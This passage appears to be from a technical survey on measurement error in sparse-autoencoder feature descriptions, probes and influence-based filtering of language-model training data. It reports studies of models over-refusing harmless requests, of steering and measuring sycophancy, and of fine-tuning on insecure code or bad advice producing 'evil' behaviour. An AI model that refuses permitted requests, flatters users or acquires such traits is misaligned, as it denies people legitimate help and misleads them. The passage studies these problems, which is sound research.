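A feature can be stable and still have the wrong description. Neuronpedia, a public website, provides automatically generated descriptions of features in many dictionaries. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked these descriptions for 200 randomly chosen features from a dictionary of about 262,000 at layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them (77.5%), the most strongly activating passages showed no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 23 had accurate descriptions and 22 had inaccurate ones. Only 11.5% of the sample therefore had both a coherent pattern and an accurate description. Allowing for sampling error alone, the share across the whole dictionary could be about 8% to 17%.

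The result covers one dictionary at one layer, and developers don't choose features at random. Meng and colleagues noticed that good descriptions were more common among features with low index numbers, which this type of dictionary prioritizes in training. A developer who searches for a clear feature and reads its passages will do better than 11.5%. But the descriptions alone are unreliable, since about half were wrong even where a pattern existed.

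A feature's description can be subtly wrong. At layer 16 of the same model, Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the most active word in its top passages was always "forever". A filter based on this feature might flag a love song that contains the word and miss a contract with no end date.

If a feature's description is wrong, its score measures a variable other than the intended concept. Even if the feature measures that variable perfectly, the score is only as useful as the variable's correlation with the concept. With a correlation of 0.3, the concept accounts for only 9% (0.3²) of the variance in the score, and scoring more documents doesn't raise that percentage.

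Automatic checks can miss this problem. They typically ask a language model to predict from the description which passages will activate the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Few of the features reappeared with another seed, but some descriptions still scored well on this check.

### Features and probes as detectors

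*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared features with probes on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the features' published descriptions, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to detect it. A language model wrote 144 training examples and about 72 test examples per concept. Some test examples were deliberately difficult, such as texts that used a relevant word in another sense.

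| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference-of-means direction | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |

Using labelled examples to choose the feature closed about 90% of the performance gap between the feature chosen by its description and the difference-of-means direction. Most of the loss therefore came from relying on the description rather than from a lack of suitable features in the dictionary. But anyone who has labelled examples can also fit a probe, which did slightly better. The test may be easier than real filtering, since counting words did almost as well as the best feature.

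The gap widened when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples per concept, which left only about 1% of the texts positive. Across the four layers, the F1 score fell from 0.90–0.93 to 0.71–0.79 for difference of means and from 0.70–0.78 to 0.24–0.32 for the described features.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from features that reappeared across seeds. It scored 0.673 on a standard test of how well the best single feature detects a concept, compared with 0.656 for an ordinary dictionary, but they didn't compare it with a plain probe. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) selected 100 fine-tuning examples by the strength and consistency of feature activations, without using descriptions, and got results comparable to those of two other selection methods.

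Researchers can also use features to remove noise from a probe. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept only the features that differed most between positive and negative examples, rebuilt the activations from them and computed new directions. They then added these directions to a model's activations to change its answers. When they used difference of means to compute the directions for Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of steering for sycophancy rose from 16% to between 20% and 26%, depending on how many features they kept. For refusal, it fell from 34% to between 26% and 32%. Each test used only 50 prompts, and none measured how well the directions detected the concept in documents.

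### Removing training pairs by reading their features

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) used feature descriptions to decide which training examples to remove. The researchers studied when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, refuses a request. From a dictionary of 12,288 features at layer 10, they selected 75 whose average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts. A language model described each feature, and two researchers scored a sample of 25 descriptions at an average of 0.76 out of 1.

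They then fitted a ridge regression on several thousand prompts. It gives each feature one weight and predicts the log probability that the model starts its answer with "I can't". The regression predicted refusals with 64% to 70% accuracy, depending on the set of prompts, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 50% to 68% of the time. The individual weights are also hard to interpret, because the largest positive weight usually belonged to a feature that, taken alone, was associated with fewer refusals.

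The training data paired 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 harmless requests with helpful answers. For each pair, Habibi and colleagues took one training step, measured the changes in the feature scores and in the probability of refusal, and calculated how the weights would shift. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog shifted a feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as intended, but it also shifted a feature for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups.

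Two of the researchers then reviewed 48 refusal pairs that had moved the weights in an unexpected direction. For each pair, they read the descriptions of the ten features it had shifted most. They marked the pair for removal if none of the ten was both relevant to the prompt and shifted in the right direction. This review removed 34 pairs. The raters' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each rater marked about 34 pairs, they disagreed on eight or nine of the 48.

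For comparison, an automatic rule removed 86 pairs whose overall influence on the weights was more like that of the opposite kind of pair. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each dataset and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Precision is the share of refusals that were for harmful prompts, and recall is the share of harmful prompts the model refused.

| Fine-tuning data | Refusals / helpful answers | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
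|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.0% | 94.9% | 74.0% |
| All pairs | 100 / 100 | 79.5% | 71.9% | 97.0% |
| 86 removed by rule | 53 / 61 | 80.0% | 72.7% | 96.0% |
| 34 removed after reading | 66 / 100 | 84.0% | 77.4% | 96.0% |

Removing the 34 pairs raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, or nine prompts out of 200, mainly because the model refused fewer harmless requests. But all 34 pairs were refusals, and a model trained on fewer refusals may refuse less often regardless of which ones were removed. The automatic rule removed more pairs but left refusals and non-refusals nearly balanced, and it raised accuracy by only one prompt. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no random-removal control, used a single training seed, and selected the pairs with prompts that overlapped the test prompts. Retraining with several seeds after removing 34 refusals at random would test whether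 reading the features helped.

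## What does a noisy measurement do to an estimated effect?

A developer deciding whether to filter out a concept needs to know how strongly it affects the trained model. If the developer estimates this effect from probe scores, errors in the scores distort the estimate. Random noise usually makes the effect look too small. Other kinds of error can make it look too large, or make a harmful concept look harmless.

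Suppose researchers take one training step on each of many documents, as Habibi and colleagues did, and record the change in the model's behaviour, Y. If X is the true amount of the concept in a document, a simple model is

Y = α + βX + ε

where β is the effect of one more unit of the concept, α is a constant and ε stands for everything else that influences Y. The researchers can't observe X, so they regress Y on a probe's score, W. Nobody seems to have published this regression for a probe, so the figures for training documents here are calculations from the model. The real measurements come from economics, epidemiology and political science.

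### Attenuation

In the classical case the score is the truth plus noise, W = X + U, and U is independent of both X and ε. Least squares estimates the slope as the covariance of W and Y divided by the variance of W. The noise is unrelated to Y, so the covariance is β·var(X), the same as without noise. But the noise adds to the variance of W, so the slope tends to

β · var(X) / (var(X) + var(U)) = λβ

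The fraction λ is the reliability of the score. With λ = 0.6, an effect of 0.5 appears as 0.3. In the earlier example of a probe that partly tracked formality, λ was 0.26, so the same effect would appear as 0.13 if formality itself doesn't influence the behaviour.

The shrinkage is milder if researchers standardise the score, which is common because probe scores have no natural unit. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) analyses this case for political measures such as ideology. When researchers divide the score by its own standard deviation to estimate the effect of one standard deviation of the true quantity, the slope is multiplied by √λ rather than λ. Noise inflates the score's standard deviation, so dividing by it cancels part of the attenuation. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 77% of the true value. Applying the textbook correction, which divides the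 estimate by 0.6, would then overshoot the true value by 29%.

A more general rule covers other kinds of error. As long as the score is unrelated to ε,

slope of Y on W = β × (slope of X on W)

The second factor is the slope from a regression of the true amount of the concept on the score. Under classical noise, this slope equals λ, which is always below 1, but under other kinds of error it can exceed 1.

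### Yes-or-no labels

The error in a probe's flag always depends on the true value, because the probe can only miss documents that contain the concept and only wrongly flag documents that don't. The flag therefore can't have classical noise, which is independent of the true value.

The multiplier is still easy to derive. Let p₁ be the share of flagged documents that contain the concept, and p₀ the share of unflagged documents that do. If documents with the concept change the behaviour by β more than the others, the average change is α + βp₁ among flagged documents and α + βp₀ among unflagged ones. The difference is β(p₁ − p₀). Since 1 − p₀ is the share of unflagged documents that the probe classified correctly, the multiplier is

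(share of flagged that are right) + (share of unflagged that are right) − 1

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) credits this result to a 1973 paper by Dennis Aigner. The result assumes that documents the probe misclassifies have the same average effect as other documents of the same true kind.

For the probe in the earlier table, which flagged 6,700 of 100,000 documents, the multiplier is 1,800/6,700 + 93,100/93,300 − 1, or about 0.27. An effect of 0.5 would appear as 0.13. Wrong flags cause almost all of the loss, since 73% of the flagged documents are harmless but only 0.2% of the unflagged ones are harmful. If half the collection contained the concept, the same probe would have a multiplier of 0.85. A test on a planted dataset where half the documents contain the concept can therefore make attenuation look much less serious than it would be in a real collection.

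With more than two categories, misclassification can make some effects look too large. Suppose mildly harmful documents change the behaviour by 0.1 and severely harmful ones by 0.9, and a fifth of the documents labelled mild are in fact severe. The mild category then appears to have an effect of 0.26. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) proved that misclassification generally turns each category's coefficient into a weighted mixture of the true ones. In the audits it studied, which infer people's race from names and addresses, estimated disparities shrank towards the majority group even when the labels' overall accuracy was high.

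### Comparing whole training sets

Researchers could also train one model on each of several large subsets, and regress the models' behaviour on the share of documents that the probe flags. The same probe can then exaggerate the effect. It flags 90% of the documents with the concept and 5% of the rest, so in a subset where the true share is X, the flagged share is

0.9X + 0.05(1 − X) = 0.85X + 0.05

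If one subset has none of the concept and another has 10%, the probe flags 5% of the first and 13.5% of the second. The measured difference is 8.5 percentage points instead of the true 10, but the difference in behaviour is unchanged. The estimated slope of behaviour against concept frequency is therefore too steep by a factor of 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

*Bias magnification in ecologic studies* (Webster, 2007) explains this effect for epidemiology, where researchers often compare towns rather than individuals. In one example, the risk of disease is 80% for exposed people and 10% for everyone else, a difference of 0.70. The exposure measure classifies 80% of each group correctly. Comparing individuals gives an estimated difference of 0.42. Comparing two towns, with true exposure rates of 20% and 90%, means dividing the difference in their disease rates by the difference in their measured exposure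 rates. This gives 0.49/0.42 = 1.17, which is impossible because a difference between two risks cannot exceed 1.

The inflation occurs only if the subsets' true shares differ by much more than chance, as they would if researchers mixed each subset in different proportions. In random subsets of a single collection, the true shares differ only by chance, and random variation in the number of wrong flags matters as much. Averaging n documents divides both the covariance and the variance in the slope by n, so the multiplier stays at 0.27 whatever the subset size. The inflation also requires the probe's error rates to be the same in every subset. If one subset contains more text of a kind that the probe tends to misclassify, the bias can be in either direction.

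Continuous scores with classical noise don't produce this inflation. Webster notes that such noise still pulls group comparisons towards zero. But if the noise is independent across documents, it mostly averages out in large subsets with different true averages, leaving little bias.

### Scores that are predictions

A probe fitted by regression predicts the true value from the activation, so its error differs from noise added to the true value. *Addressing complex structures of measurement error arising in the exposure assessment* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of error. In classical error, the observed value W is the true value X plus an error U that is independent of X, so W = X + U. In Berkson error, U is instead independent of W, and X = W + U.

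Least-squares predictions resemble the Berkson case. On the population used for fitting, the remaining error is uncorrelated with the prediction, because otherwise different weights would have predicted better. The slope of X on W is then 1, and the estimated effect isn't attenuated. A probe's correlation with the truth is therefore not enough to determine the bias. For example, two scores may each have a squared correlation of 0.6 with the true concept. If the first has classical noise, an effect of 0.5 is estimated as 0.3. If the second is a least-squares prediction fitted to the same population, the estimate is 0.5, though with a larger standard error than the true values would give.

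Most probes don't meet the conditions for this favourable case. Regularisation compresses predictions towards the average, which inflates the slope. In the earlier ridge example, the penalty reduced the weight on the genuine direction from 0.25 to 0.19, and that alone would make an effect look about 1.3 times its true size. Probes fitted to synthetic extremes and then applied to ordinary documents have no guaranteed slope. Scores like those of Rosser and Lee, who scaled the direction to length one, have no guaranteed slope either, because one unit of the score doesn't correspond to one unit of the concept.

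Compression can also happen in measurements that aren't predictions. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) cites earlier findings that errors in reported earnings are negatively correlated with true earnings. A feature that responds too weakly to the strongest examples of its concept would have the same kind of error. Suppose the score is W = 0.5X + U, where the true value X has a variance of 1 and the noise U has a variance of 0.1. The estimated effect is then 0.5/(0.25 + 0.1), or 1.43, times the true effect, so an effect of 0.5 appears as 0.71. If the errors more than offset increases in the true value, the score falls as the concept increases and the estimate changes sign.

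Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, divide the error of a machine-generated measure into two parts: the difference between the fitted model and the ideal one, and random noise in the output. They also allow a document's measurement error to be related to the other influences on its outcome, which the classical analysis rules out. In their simulations, ordinary regression sometimes estimated about half the true effect and sometimes well over it. Their correction uses several measurements of each text, but it assumes that the fitted model matches the ideal one. That is a strong assumption for a probe, because a probe always gives the same score for the same activation, so nearly all of its error comes from the difference between the fitted model and the ideal one.

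### Adding a second variable

Researchers often add other variables to a regression to rule out alternative explanations. In a study of training documents, an obvious choice is length. If length is correlated with the concept, adding it removes some of the genuine variation in the score but none of the noise. Let R² be the share of the score's variance that length explains. After adjusting for length, the remaining variance is (1 − R²)var(W). The noise still accounts for (1 − λ)var(W), which leaves (λ − R²)var(W) for the concept. The reliability of what remains is

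(λ − R²) / (1 − R²)

With λ = 0.6 and R² = 0.3, reliability falls to 0.43, and an effect of 0.5 appears as 0.21 instead of 0.3.

Even reliable scores can become much noisier once a regression adjusts for group averages. *Reliable Panel Regression* (Rosenberg, 2026) examines country statistics in regressions that adjust for each country's average, which leaves only changes within countries. In one dataset, national income per person had a reliability of 0.97. Adjusting for country lowered it to 0.90, and adjusting for both country and year lowered it to 0.25. The paper shows that noise alone can make an estimate shrink after such adjustments, though researchers often conclude from the shrinkage that the original association was spurious. The same could happen if researchers adjusted for the source of each document, because a probe may distinguish forum posts from textbooks reliably but rank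 the posts within a forum poorly.

Part of the lost effect moves to the second variable in the regression. *mecor* (2021), which describes a statistical software package, gives the general formulas. Suppose the score and length both have a standard deviation of 1 and are positively correlated, with the same λ and R² as before. Even if length has no influence on behaviour, its coefficient will be about 0.16. If its true effect is −0.10, it will appear as +0.06, so random noise in the score has reversed the sign of length's coefficient. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (2024) addresses this problem in school data, where a pupil's social background can seem to influence teachers' assessments partly because test scores measure ability imperfectly.

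*Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of noise in a control variable. In the paper's basic model, a less reliable control variable left a stronger spurious association between the other variable and the outcome. A larger sample made this spurious association more likely to reach statistical significance. Researchers who control for a concept with a noisy probe could therefore conclude with great confidence that, for example, document length matters when it doesn't.

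Adding a variable can also help if that variable causes the probe's error. In the formality example, formality was the only source of error, so adding it to the regression raises the reliability from 26% to 100%. Before adjusting for length or formality, researchers need to know whether that variable accompanies the concept in the documents or only influences the probe's score. The formula above applies only in the first case, because it assumes that the noise is unrelated to the added variable.

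### Errors that are related to the outcome

Noise in the outcome is usually less harmful than noise in the cause. Suppose a judge's numerical rating of the model's behaviour is Y + V, where the noise V is independent of everything else. The noise changes neither the covariance between the rating and the score nor the variance of the score, so the estimated slope is still right on average, but less precise. If the noise doubles the unexplained variance, using twice as many documents restores the precision.

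Yes-or-no outcomes are an exception. Suppose a judge flags 90% of misaligned answers and 5% of the others. If filtering cuts the true rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 10%, the measured rate falls from 22% to 13.5%, a drop of 8.5 points instead of 10.

Errors in the outcome also cause bias when they share a source with errors in the score. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the example of people who report both their exposure and their illness in one questionnaire. The equivalent in AI research would be using the same probe to score the training documents and to grade the retrained model's answers. If the probe gives higher scores to formal text, and formal training documents make the model's answers more formal, the researchers will find an effect even if the concept has none.

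The most damaging errors are differential: among documents with the same true value, the ones the probe gets wrong have different effects on the model. A probe for flattery might, for example, wrongly flag essays that criticise flattery. Suppose the 4,900 harmless documents that the probe flags each reduce flattery by 0.2, the other harmless documents have no effect, and every flattering document increases flattery by 0.5. The average effect of the flagged documents is then

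(1,800 × 0.5 − 4,900 × 0.2) / 6,700 = −0.012

The unflagged documents have an average effect of 0.001. Flattering documents actually increase flattery by 0.51 more than the rest, but regressing on the flags gives a slightly negative estimate. Recall and precision are still 90% and 27%, the same as when the estimate was only too small, so error rates alone can't reveal that the sign is wrong.

### An audit of AI-generated labels

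In November 2026, Farahat measured the consequences of differential error by estimating how much more remote jobs pay, using 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements that stated a salary. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model, labelled each job as remote or not based on its advertisement. LinkedIn also has a field in which employers can mark a job as remote, and 13.4% had done so. Farahat used this field as a benchmark, then checked 650 advertisements by having a person and a language model classify them without seeing the salary.

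The labels looked excellent by the usual test, since about 95% of the jobs that the model labelled remote were remote according to the advertisement's text. But the pay gap estimated from these labels was 0.086 on a logarithmic scale, or about 9%, compared with 0.150 using the employers' field and about 0.14 after correcting the labels with the hand-checked sample.

The main problem was that the model missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. Within groups of similar jobs, the missed ones paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. The model tended to detect remote work when it was mentioned at the top of a short advertisement, but to miss a single mention in a long one, and long advertisements were typically for better-paid jobs. About half of the missed advertisements didn't mention the work arrangement at all, so those misses weren't reading errors.

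Farahat then used the employers' field to remove one type of error at a time:

| Labels used in the regression | Estimated pay gap |
|---|---|
| Employers' field | 0.150 |
| Language model | 0.086 |
| Language model, wrong flags removed | 0.077 |
| Language model, misses removed | 0.153 |
| As many misses in each group, chosen at random | 0.128 |

Removing the misses eliminated the bias, while removing the wrong flags didn't help. The last row shows that random misses would have caused only about a third of the bias. The other two thirds arose because the model tended to miss better-paid jobs. In the group where remote work was most common, the bias reversed the sign of the estimated pay gap. Remote jobs there paid 0.050 more according to the employers' field but 0.036 less according to the model's labels. Random errors would have reduced the gap only to 0.033.

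Precision was the wrong check for these labels because it depends only on flagged items, and the damage came from items the model hadn't flagged. Recall would have shown that the model missed items, but not that those items were unusually well paid. Similarly, a developer who reads only the documents a probe flags can't discover that it misses the most harmful ones.

Precision can be informative in other cases. Farahat describes a study in which Battaglia and colleagues read the 26 advertisements that a classifier had flagged in a random sample of 1,000 job advertisements in San Diego. Nine of the flags were wrong, which was enough to bias the estimate substantially. When a label is rare and its errors are random, wrong flags cause most of the bias. Farahat calculates that if 3% of items belong to the category, random misses must outnumber wrong flags by about 33 to 1 to cause half the bias.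 But if the classifier misses half of the true cases, and the outcomes of caught and missed cases differ by half the true effect, misses cause half the bias at a ratio of only 1.4 to 1. Researchers can't tell which case applies without reading some of the unflagged items.

Failing to label some remote jobs also changed how much weight the regression gave to different jobs. The pay gap varied between industries, and regressions with controls give more weight to the effect in the smaller group. When the regression used the employers' field, 81% of the weight fell on the gap for jobs that were already remote. The model's labels made remote jobs look half as common, which raised this weight to 92%. The gap was smaller for those jobs than for the others, so the shift lowered the estimate further and accounted for about a fifth of the total bias.

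Labelling more advertisements wouldn't have reduced the bias, which depends on the labels' errors. It would only have reduced the standard error, which falls as 1/√N. When Farahat drew repeated samples of 10,000 advertisements, fewer than 10% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the benchmark value. At the full sample size, none of 200 did. Rosenberg found the same pattern in simulations with classical noise. For example, suppose the true effect is 0.5, but noise in a probe's scores reduces the estimate to 0.3. With 1,000 documents and a standard error of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, which includes the true effect. With 100,000 documents, it runs from about 0.26 to 0.34, and the true effect is far outside it.

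## How does a wrong direction change an influence estimate?

The calculations so far used a probe's score as a measurement of each document. Concept influence instead uses the probe's score on a test prompt as the target, so a wrong direction affects every estimate in the ranking, and adding documents doesn't average the error out.

### Concept influence, step by step

Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. The parameters move by a small amount Δp until the total gradient is zero again. This move changes the gradient of the average loss by about HΔp, where H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The extra weight adds ε∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. These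 two changes have to cancel, so

HΔp + ε∇L(z) = 0

Δp = −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

When the parameters move, so does the activation on a test prompt x. Let Jₓ be the matrix of derivatives of that activation with respect to the parameters. For each unit of extra weight, the activation shifts by

s(z) = −JₓH⁻¹∇L(z)

Concept influence is the part of this shift that lies along the concept direction v:

I_v(z) = v · s(z)

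A positive value means that giving z more weight would raise the probe's reading on the test prompt. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in the reading is −I_v(z)/n.

Kowal and colleagues get the same number without computing s(z) for each example. They multiply the gradient of the probe's reading by H⁻¹ once, then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient.

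The probe's layer limits what concept influence can detect. Parameters in later layers don't affect the activations the probe reads. They could still enter the calculation through H, but EK-FAC, the usual approximation, treats parameters in different layers as uncorrelated, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains. So with EK-FAC, a training example that changes the model's answers only through later layers has a concept influence of zero.

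### Four shortcuts and their errors

Kowal and colleagues show that simplifying concept influence in several steps yields two methods that need much less compute. Each step adds its own error.

Replacing H with the identity matrix ignores curvature by treating the loss as equally curved in every direction. Suppose a model has two parameters, the first with a curvature of 10 and the second with a curvature of 1, and the probe's reading rises equally with both. Example A pushes the first parameter by 2, and example B pushes the second by 1. Without curvature, A scores 2 and B scores 1. Including curvature lowers A's score to 0.2, because the rest of the training data holds the first parameter in place. B's score stays at 1, so B now ranks higher.

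In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested how cruder approximations of curvature affect influence scores, using small networks that classify handwritten digits. They retrained about 5,000 times per setting and checked how well the scores predicted the results. More accurate curvature generally gave better predictions, but a small curvature error could cause a large share of the lost accuracy. After ten passes through the data, the first simplification accounted for 3.5% of the total curvature error but 72% of the total loss in predictive accuracy. They also found that in deeper networks, EK-FAC gets both the directions and the size of the curvature wrong. An error bound that Zhu and Cangelosi derive for EK-FAC assumes that the directions are right, so it is too optimistic for such networks.

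All the approximations that Hong and colleagues tested kept some curvature. Paulo and colleagues dropped it in a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on bad advice, and filtering by the cosine similarity between gradients worked almost as well as filtering with EK-FAC. Ignoring curvature seems to make filtering only slightly worse for fine-tuning data of that kind.

**Setting the kernel to the identity.** Let g(z) be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the training text's own activation. By the chain rule, the score without curvature becomes

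−v · M g(z), with M = JₓJ_zᵀ

where J_z is the equivalent of Jₓ for the training text. The matrix M, which Kowal and colleagues call the cross-input kernel, converts a push on the training text's activation into a movement of the test prompt's activation. Setting M to the identity assumes that every push carries over to every prompt unchanged.

In reality, a push may carry over strongly between two medical questions and hardly at all from a poem to a medical question. M can also turn one direction into another. Suppose training on an example of faulty arithmetic pushes the activation along a "careless error" direction, perpendicular to the "evil" direction, and M converts a third of this push into movement towards "evil" on the test prompt. Training on this example makes the model more evil, but the shortcut gives the example a score of zero.

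**Projection difference.** The vector −g(z) points the way the activation would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Projection difference, which comes from earlier work on character traits, replaces it with a difference between two activations:

v · [a(q, y) − a(q, y′)]

Here q is the training prompt, y is the training answer and y′ is the model's own answer to q. Kowal and colleagues treat the gradient and the difference as roughly proportional, but their ratio can vary between examples, which changes the ranking. The model's own answer is also a single random draw, so another draw would give a different score.

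The vector filter leaves out the model's own answer and scores each training example by v · a(q, y). Its error is the score of the omitted answer. Suppose one training answer scores 5 for flattery where the model's own answer would have scored 4.8, and another scores 3 where the model's own answer would have scored 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, although training on it would teach the model almost nothing new.

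| Method | Score | What it leaves out | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept influence | v · s(z), with EK-FAC | Links between layers | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | v · [a(q, y) − a(q, y′)] | Curvature, and how training on one text affects another | 142 |
| Vector filter | v · a(q, y) | The same, and what the model would have answered anyway | 57 |

An ordinary influence function took 1,161 seconds, so using a concept as the target adds almost no time. The times for both gradient methods don't include computing the inverse curvature, so the real gap is wider.

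### What a wrong angle does to the ranking

Each of these scores is the dot product of v with a vector that doesn't depend on v. The scores are therefore linear in v, so the same formula describes how a wrong direction changes each one.

Let v be the true direction and v′ the fitted one, both of length one, with an angle θ between them. Then v′ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u, where u is a direction of length one perpendicular to v. The influence estimate splits in the same way:

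I_v′(z) = cos θ · I_v(z) + sin θ · I_u(z)

The factor cos θ shrinks every example's true influence by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the ranking as long as the angle is below 90 degrees. The other term can change the ranking because it adds a different amount to each example's estimate, depending on that example's influence on the unrelated direction u.

How much damage it does depends on how widely the influences on u vary. Let r be their standard deviation divided by that of the true influences. If the two sets of influences are uncorrelated, the correlation between the estimates and the true influences is

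cos θ / √(cos²θ + r² sin²θ)

A probe with a cosine of 0.8 to the true direction is about 37 degrees off. If influences on the true direction and on u have the same standard deviation, r is 1 and the correlation between estimated and true influences is 0.8. If influences on u have four times the standard deviation, r is 4 and the correlation drops to 0.8/√(0.64 + 5.76), or about 0.32. For normally distributed influences, the top tenth of the estimated ranking would contain 56% of the true top tenth when r is 1 and 22% when r is 4, compared with 10% for a random choice.

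The result can be worse if influences along v and u are negatively correlated. Suppose r is 4 and the correlation is −0.5, so examples that raise the reading along v tend to lower it along u. The estimates then have a correlation of about −0.19 with the true influences, and removing the top-ranked examples would tend to leave the harmful ones in the training data. If the correlation between influences along v and u were 0.5 instead, the estimates would have a correlation of 0.69 with the true influences.

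Averaging the shifts s(z) over more test prompts reduces the noise from any one prompt, but it doesn't solve the problem because v′ stays the same.

Influence scores are also noisy without a probe. When Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with different random seeds, the scores from different runs had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. If a correlation of 0.8 reflects a stable part plus independent noise, each run's scores have a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, with the stable part. A direction error that would by itself reduce the correlation with the stable part to 0.8 would, together with this noise, reduce it to about 0.72.

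### Why the cosine alone can mislead

In the example, the same cosine of 0.8 led to correlations of 0.8 and 0.32. The two rankings can also agree closely when the cosine is low. If a probe has a cosine of only 0.1 to the true direction and r is 0.01, the correlation between the rankings is 0.995.

A better measure weights each direction by how much the data vary along it:

v′ᵀΣv / √(v′ᵀΣv′ · vᵀΣv)

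where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This variance-weighted cosine, also known as the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, equals the correlation between the scores that the two directions give to the same texts.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used the weighted cosine to predict how well a probe fitted in one domain would work in another. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The activations had 8,192 dimensions, but most of their variance lay in fewer than 100. The ordinary cosine treats all dimensions equally, so random probe weights in the thousands of dimensions with little variance can hide real agreement between two probes.

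*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) suggests also using the measure for data filtering and attribution, but leaves this to future work. It notes that computing the measure requires labelled examples from the new domain, and that the measure's predictions are much worse for difference-of-means directions, the kind Goodfire used.

Concept influence also requires a different covariance matrix from a vector filter, because it depends on how the shifts s(z) vary rather than how documents' activations vary. Documents might differ very little along some direction even though training on them moves the test activation along it by widely different amounts. The published comparisons use the covariance of activations, so they provide little evidence about rankings by influence. Researchers could check those rankings directly by fitting the probe to several samples of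 examples, computing the influences with each probe, and correlating the results. This would detect instability caused by having few examples, but not a misleading correlation that all the samples share.

### Directions that the model doesn't use

A probe can detect a concept accurately using a direction that has no effect on the model's output, as the least-squares probes of Emneby and colleagues did. Whether this matters depends on what the probe is used for.

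Suppose the later layers of a model use direction v to detect flattery, but a probe measures flattery along a perpendicular direction u that those layers don't use. Suppose also that the coordinates along v and u have a correlation of 0.95 in the training documents. A vector filter that uses u then ranks the documents almost as well as one that uses v, as long as that correlation holds.

The same probe can be useless as the target of an influence function. The estimates identify which examples would raise the reading along u, but raising that reading doesn't make the model flatter anyone. The true influence term in the formula is zero because cos θ is zero. The ranking is informative only if examples that change the reading along u also tend to change the reading along v. That may happen if an earlier layer computes both from the same information, but high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee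 it.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, in which Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated sequence. An induction head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. Chen and colleagues computed each training example's influence on this behaviour in four small models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, delayed the formation of the heads, while removing the same number at random had almost no effect.

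When the target was changed to measure only whether the head found the right place, and not whether it copied the token, the selected examples were less effective. This target still measured part of the real mechanism, so a direction that the model does not use at all could do worse.

Before using a direction as a target, researchers can add it to the model's activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Kowal and colleagues took their directions from earlier work on persona vectors, which had used them to control a model's character traits. Their good results for concept influence therefore apply to directions that affect behaviour, and may not extend to a probe chosen for its accuracy.

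### Four methods compared by retraining

Kowal and colleagues compared concept influence, projection difference, the vector filter and ordinary influence functions on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets: extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and faulty solutions to school math problems from GSM8K. A language model scored the resulting models' answers for "evil" and sycophancy on a 100-point scale.

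For the two gradient methods, they used the fine-tuned model's own answers that the judge rated highest for the trait as test cases. Using the top answer gave similar results to using the average of the top five. Before retraining, they removed examples from either the top or bottom of each ranking.

| Model and trait | How the methods compared |
|---|---|
| Qwen, evil | Concept influence did best on all four datasets. The vector filter and projection difference beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice. |
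| Qwen, sycophancy | Concept influence and projection difference beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. |
| Llama, both traits | Ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a direction. Insecure code caused no misalignment in this model. |

Projection difference worked for sycophancy, which fits the derivation. Qwen already scored about 5 for sycophancy before fine-tuning, and Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own answer helped identify the examples that would make it more sycophantic.

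Training on the 10–20% of examples with the highest scores often produced a more evil model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report an evil score of about 10 with the selected examples and about 1 with the full dataset.

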